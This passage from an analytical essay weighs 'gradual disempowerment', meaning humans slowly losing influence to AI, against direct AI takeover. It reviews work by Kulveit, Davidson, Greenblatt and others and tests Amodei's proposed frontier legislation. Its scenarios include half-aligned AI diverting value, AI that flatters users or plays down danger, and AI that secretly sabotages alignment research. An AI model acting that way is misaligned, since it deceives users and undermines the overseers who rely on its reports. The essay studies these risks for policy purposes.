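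In a comment on the paper, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, pointed out that few people now regret the aristocracy's decline. He asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. Duvenaud, replying to a similar suggestion, that people could extend their moral concern to AI, observed that whoever takes over is usually glad they did. He asked whether AI would extend its concern to humans.

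Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds that gradual scenarios leave out the kind of resistance that kings faced. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but overlook feedback that could slow it, such as people noticing what is happening and organizing against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Today AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on its use. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by people expecting very advanced AI. Such a break could redirect or stop the development of that AI before it arrives. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different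 paths because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

But the machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and a strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance would have to succeed early. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution but assume that security forces equipped with AI would suppress it. He accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, but does not discuss whether a few humans would keep power then. If a government crushed a revolt, the people commanding its security forces would be obvious candidates to keep power.

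### Davidson's own best version

Davidson tried to write the most convincing scenario he could, and it came close to what Roger had asked for. He left out the small elite because he thought it would be too hard to dislodge. In his scenario, about 20 companies in several rival blocs develop frontier AI, and hundreds more adapt it for particular markets. Their AI does not seek power, but it is not fully aligned and puts some of its effort into ends that are worthless to humans. Companies that use it anyway gain an advantage over those that do not.

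People then adopt beliefs that excuse their behavior. They ask who they are to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips, and they claim not to care what happens in 20 years. They prefer AI that plays down the danger, and developers gradually stop offering AI that is truthful about it, because such AI makes them look bad. Some people see the problem and invest carefully, but they have to use the same half-aligned AI to keep up. They also tend to start fewer AI companies, so their share shrinks.

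Eventually AI gives the people who deploy it a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99% of the value to its own ends. The loss might be only relative, leaving people richer than they are now. Davidson thought this would weaken the selfish reasons for stopping, since hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop and they would not expect to die. Rival countries would also struggle to trust a deal. Each country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of the other's AI to check that it will honor the deal, but neither country would give that access to a foreign AI it had not checked itself.

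Davidson found this scenario coherent but still unlikely, partly because he expected fewer people to control AI, which would make agreement easier. It also met only one of his two remaining conditions, because all humans lose power but misalignment is the cause. So he tried a version where researchers have solved alignment. Companies could build truthful AI, but their customers prefer flattery, and the companies deceive themselves so thoroughly that even their executives have no truthful AI to consult. A truth-seeking minority could keep its wealth through strategy-stealing and still lose a vote on how humanity uses the resources of space. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected. He still thought the risk was fairly small, because AI has to be truthful where users can check it, and that honesty may well carry over to other subjects.

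The main version requires AI to stay half-aligned for years. Davidson doubted this would happen because people could set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment. Each would think more than 100 times as fast as a human, so three years would give it over three centuries of thinking time. If these systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

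Davidson acknowledged that half-aligned AI might still persist if alignment keeps getting harder as AI becomes more capable. His own scenario suggests it might also persist because people no longer want AI that tells them the truth. Better alignment research will not help people who refuse to use the results. But nearly everyone with real power would have to refuse, including the people with the most to lose.

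## What should change in practice: act now, wait, or put takeover first

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy for gradual disempowerment. The first is to measure how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital. The second is to limit AI's influence, such as with laws that require a human to oversee critical decisions. The third is to strengthen people's own influence, perhaps through AI delegates that represent them faithfully and can keep up with automated competitors. The fourth, which is more a research program than a policy, is to learn how to align whole systems. Researchers could, for example, use ecology and institutional economics to study how a civilization of interacting people and AI systems could keep serving human values.

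Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting around it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least influence. More democracy would not necessarily help either. A direct democracy might serve its citizens worse in the long run, because the state would be more exposed to a culture that had drifted away from human interests.

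So the remedies are either temporary or at an early stage, which is a reason to work on takeover. One alignment researcher found the argument important and did not know how to refute it, but admitted to an impulse to dismiss it because they had many ideas about technical alignment and none about gradual disempowerment. The researcher chose to keep working on alignment but suggested that others in the field consider switching.

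### Which danger comes first

The simplest reason to put takeover first is that it may happen sooner. If AI seizes control in 2027, it will hardly matter who would have owned the economy in 2040. Christiano's 2019 essay described a slow loss of control, but the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now sees a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Kulveit considers the risk of a rapid loss of control unacceptably high, and thinks gradual disempowerment matters most if that does not happen first.

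AI development appears to be speeding up, at least at Anthropic. METR, an independent AI evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

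Faster AI progress would bring a takeover closer, but it would also leave less time to respond to gradual disempowerment. One reader of the 2025 paper complained that the word "gradual" suggests many decades, when the process could take from a few months to several years. Evidence that progress is speeding up therefore makes work on takeover more urgent, but it also weakens the case for leaving gradual disempowerment until later.

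The two problems also overlap. Growing dependence on AI makes a takeover harder to stop, and Kulveit expects gradual disempowerment to make coups more likely. Keeping people in real command of weapons would help against both, so even someone who thinks takeover is much more urgent has reason to support it.

### Waiting until the problem appears

Davidson would leave most work on gradual disempowerment for later. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will resist. By contrast, people would have time to study gradual disempowerment as it developed, and they could use powerful AI to help unless that AI was severely misaligned. If everyone stood to lose everything, they would also have an extremely strong incentive to solve the problem.

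Kulveit heard similar answers often over a year and a half of conversations, and wrote an essay about them. He compares them to a shell game in which the hard part of the problem is always under a different shell. People answer worries about the economy by pointing to the state, worries about the state by pointing to culture and democracy, and worries about culture by pointing back to the economy or the state. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but all of these institutions would be coming to need people less at the same time.

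In Kulveit's experience, alignment researchers often leave the problem to future AI. They expect aligned AI to solve it, and think humanity is doomed anyway without aligned AI. He replies that this AI will probably be the product of a powerful company or government rather than a faithful personal representative running in someone's garage, and that weaker AI will already have changed how that institution works and what it rewards.

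However, it is often sensible to pass a problem to someone better equipped to solve it. Davidson also says that the leaders of a few states and AI companies would act, advised by honest AI. His argument fails only if those people would be unable or unwilling to act by the time they saw the need. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment may undermine the usual ways of correcting course and cause harms that people do not easily recognize. Ordinary citizens seem the most exposed, since they might discover the problem only when their government no longer needed them. Leaders would be able to respond for longer, but they might have little reason to do so on everyone else's behalf.

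A gradual change can also be hard to recognize while it is happening. Suppose employers respond to AI by hiring fewer office workers, without dismissing anyone. No layoffs would draw attention to the change, and economists might argue for years over how much AI had caused it, rather than higher interest rates or a weak economy. Even a clear answer would only partly show whether people were losing influence, because a fall in office jobs does not necessarily reduce it.

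Measurement should start now, because nobody will be able to go back and record how many major corporate decisions people were still making in 2026, and it is fairly cheap. Work should also start now on any legal protection that people can win only while governments and employers still need them. Davidson's advice to wait is more persuasive for severe limits on useful AI, which are much more expensive.

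### A way to avoid talking about takeover

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, predicts that people will misuse the idea of gradual disempowerment much as they did Christiano's writings. He thinks those writings were valuable but also helped people justify safety work that does not even try to remain effective for much more powerful AI, especially inside AI companies. Similarly, someone uncomfortable with the idea of AI takeover could talk about gradual disempowerment instead and still count as part of the AI safety movement. His example is a Vox article about Christiano's scenario, headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Ngo thought Christiano and Vox had both played down elements such as robot armies to distance themselves from more dramatic scenarios.

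Another participant expected people who mainly care about the present harms of AI to adopt the term "gradual disempowerment". That could divert money and attention from existential risk, or make the issue partisan.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that this mostly did not match his experience. He thinks gradual disempowerment is not a very convenient excuse for doing routine safety work at an AI company, because it raises the question of who will hold power even if that company succeeds. He added that the people who prefer not to think about it include some who expect a takeover to kill everyone very soon and some who want their favorite company to win the race. Kulveit's essay describes a similar reaction, which he calls a flinch, in which smart people follow the argument for a while and then turn to a more familiar form of AI risk.

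Ngo answered that he did not expect much misuse yet, because most people now working on the idea are sincere and already worried about takeover. Kulveit's readers gave less flattering explanations for the flinch. They said that some people hear a short summary and think the idea is wrong, and others don't have time to read a long paper on yet another theory of what AI will do to civilization.

None of this bears on whether humans would lose their influence, because people can use a true idea as an excuse or ignore a false one for bad reasons. Ngo's warning is more useful as advice on how to organize the work. He suggests that a research field built around empowering humans could address both dangers, which would make it harder to use one to avoid the other.

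### Why the probability estimates differ

Davidson guessed in 2025 that scenarios where all humans lose power even though technical alignment is solved are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". A commenter arguing with Roger put the chance of something like "gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy" at "40%-ish" and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI, after precautions, at about 10%. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch wrote of an "additional 50% chance" that humanity will gradually cede control to artificial general intelligence in a way that leads to extinction, with 80% of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040.

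These numbers are compatible because they measure different outcomes. Davidson's is a ratio, and it covers only cases where alignment has succeeded and all humans lose power. The 40% also includes outcomes where a few people keep power. Someone who puts extreme power concentration at 36% would, by Davidson's ratio, put the loss of power by all humans at about 3.6%. The total is roughly 40%, which matches the commenter's estimate.

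Critch's 50% is harder to reconcile with Davidson's view. It covers only outcomes in which everyone dies, which is much worse than the commenter's outcome, but it covers them whether or not the AI is aligned. Christiano might classify much of this risk as misalignment, as in his dispute with Critch over automated companies. Three years earlier, Critch had put extinction through a race between cultures at 10% or more, so these estimates are personal judgments that can change a lot. They don't show where another researcher would do the most good.

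### Greenblatt's proposals

*The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) suggests what people who worry about gradual disempowerment should do. Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the suggestions and doubts that all humans would lose power this way. The "intelligence curse" is the related concern that most people will lose their power because their labor is no longer valuable.

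One proposal would require AI companies to let third parties fine-tune their models, that is, train them further to change how they behave. Telecom rules can similarly make the owner of a network open it to rival providers. The AI companies could keep their models secret, or hand them to secure outside firms to provide the access. Many businesses could then compete to offer versions that serve their users better. Greenblatt hopes this would spread power as openly released models do, with less risk to security. The proposal would still need a safeguard against uses such as making biological weapons, and rules to stop AI companies from regaining control through their terms of service.

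Such access could help create what Greenblatt wants most, an aligned AI representative for every person. It would invest its user's money competitively and warn when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. Greenblatt also wants greater public awareness, through transparency, demonstrations of what AI can do and more frequent releases. People could then negotiate while they still have power. More frequent releases would also bring the AI available to them closer to what companies use internally.

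Greenblatt gives low priority to tools that help humans and AI work together. Companies already have huge incentives to build them, and the tools may speed up automation as much as they prolong the need for people. Greenblatt would also leave most research on aligning whole civilizations to future AI advisers, which is the kind of delegation Kulveit criticizes.

One critic argued that the representatives would come too late. While human skill still mattered, corporate lawyers and government departments would use AI far more effectively than a manual laborer with little time for politics. By the time AI was good enough that skill no longer mattered, the laborer would have lost any bargaining power. The critic also asked who would pay for the computing, and expected governments to insist that every representative put the law first, after which they could rewrite the law.

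Another participant replied that some politicians and companies would try to corrupt such a system, but others would have reasons to defend it. This seems right. The system would help most against AI that serves institutions instead of people, since users could choose a different version. Fine-tuning access does much less about unequal resources, because a citizen with one AI representative would still be negotiating with a government that can run tens of thousands of better ones.

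### A test of Amodei's plan

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation for the companies building the most advanced AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and further measures to slow the frontier. The rest of this section is original analysis of what the plan would do if every model behaved well but people were losing their influence anyway.

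Most of the plan would not detect gradual disempowerment. Companies would have to assess risks such as poor alignment and weak security whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such incidents. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the final principle would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A secure, well-aligned model would pass even if it could replace most office workers.

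The government could also block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It might try to use this power against mass displacement, but the harm would come from thousands of employers making separate decisions, and each model could look acceptable on its own. Lawsuits would not address this harm either. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but a company that sells a reliable product to employers who lawfully stop hiring has not been careless.

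The embedded evaluators could detect part of the problem. They would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could record how often people overrule AI and whether human approval has become a formality. METR has already estimated how much AI contributes to research at Anthropic, which is close to the kind of measurement Kulveit and colleagues want. But the evaluators would observe only AI developers, while much of the loss of influence would happen in the banks, media companies and ministries that use the developers' models. If companies can redact as much as Anthropic did, the public may not learn the most important results.

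Only the speed limit would clearly slow the process. It would require a company to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Its median estimate is that the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A law would bind competing American companies equally, so a careful company would not lose ground to domestic rivals by waiting.

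A few months would be useful only if people spent them building something more lasting. Anthropic's voluntary version is much weaker, a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that following it throughout would delay the automation of white-collar work by about four weeks. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour. Häggström wants a halt, and the AI Futures Project also wants a pause as soon as possible, but Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Even a pause in AI research would not fully address gradual disempowerment, because employers could keep replacing people with the models they already have.

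The plan could also give government a larger role. A government that can block the training of new models gains control over a vital technology just as it may be starting to need its citizens less. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and would let individual states pass stronger safety laws. Both would help, but they depend on institutions that gradual disempowerment would weaken.

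Amodei named "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), but none of the essay's five principles directly addresses that risk. Kulveit made a similar complaint about an earlier Amodei essay, which was detailed about progress in biology but vague about how the economy would work once human labor was obsolete. A modest addition would be to require large employers and government agencies, as well as AI developers, to report which major decisions they have handed to AI and whether a person can still reverse them. These reports would not slow anything down, but they would give voters and legislators information they could use while they still have the power to act.
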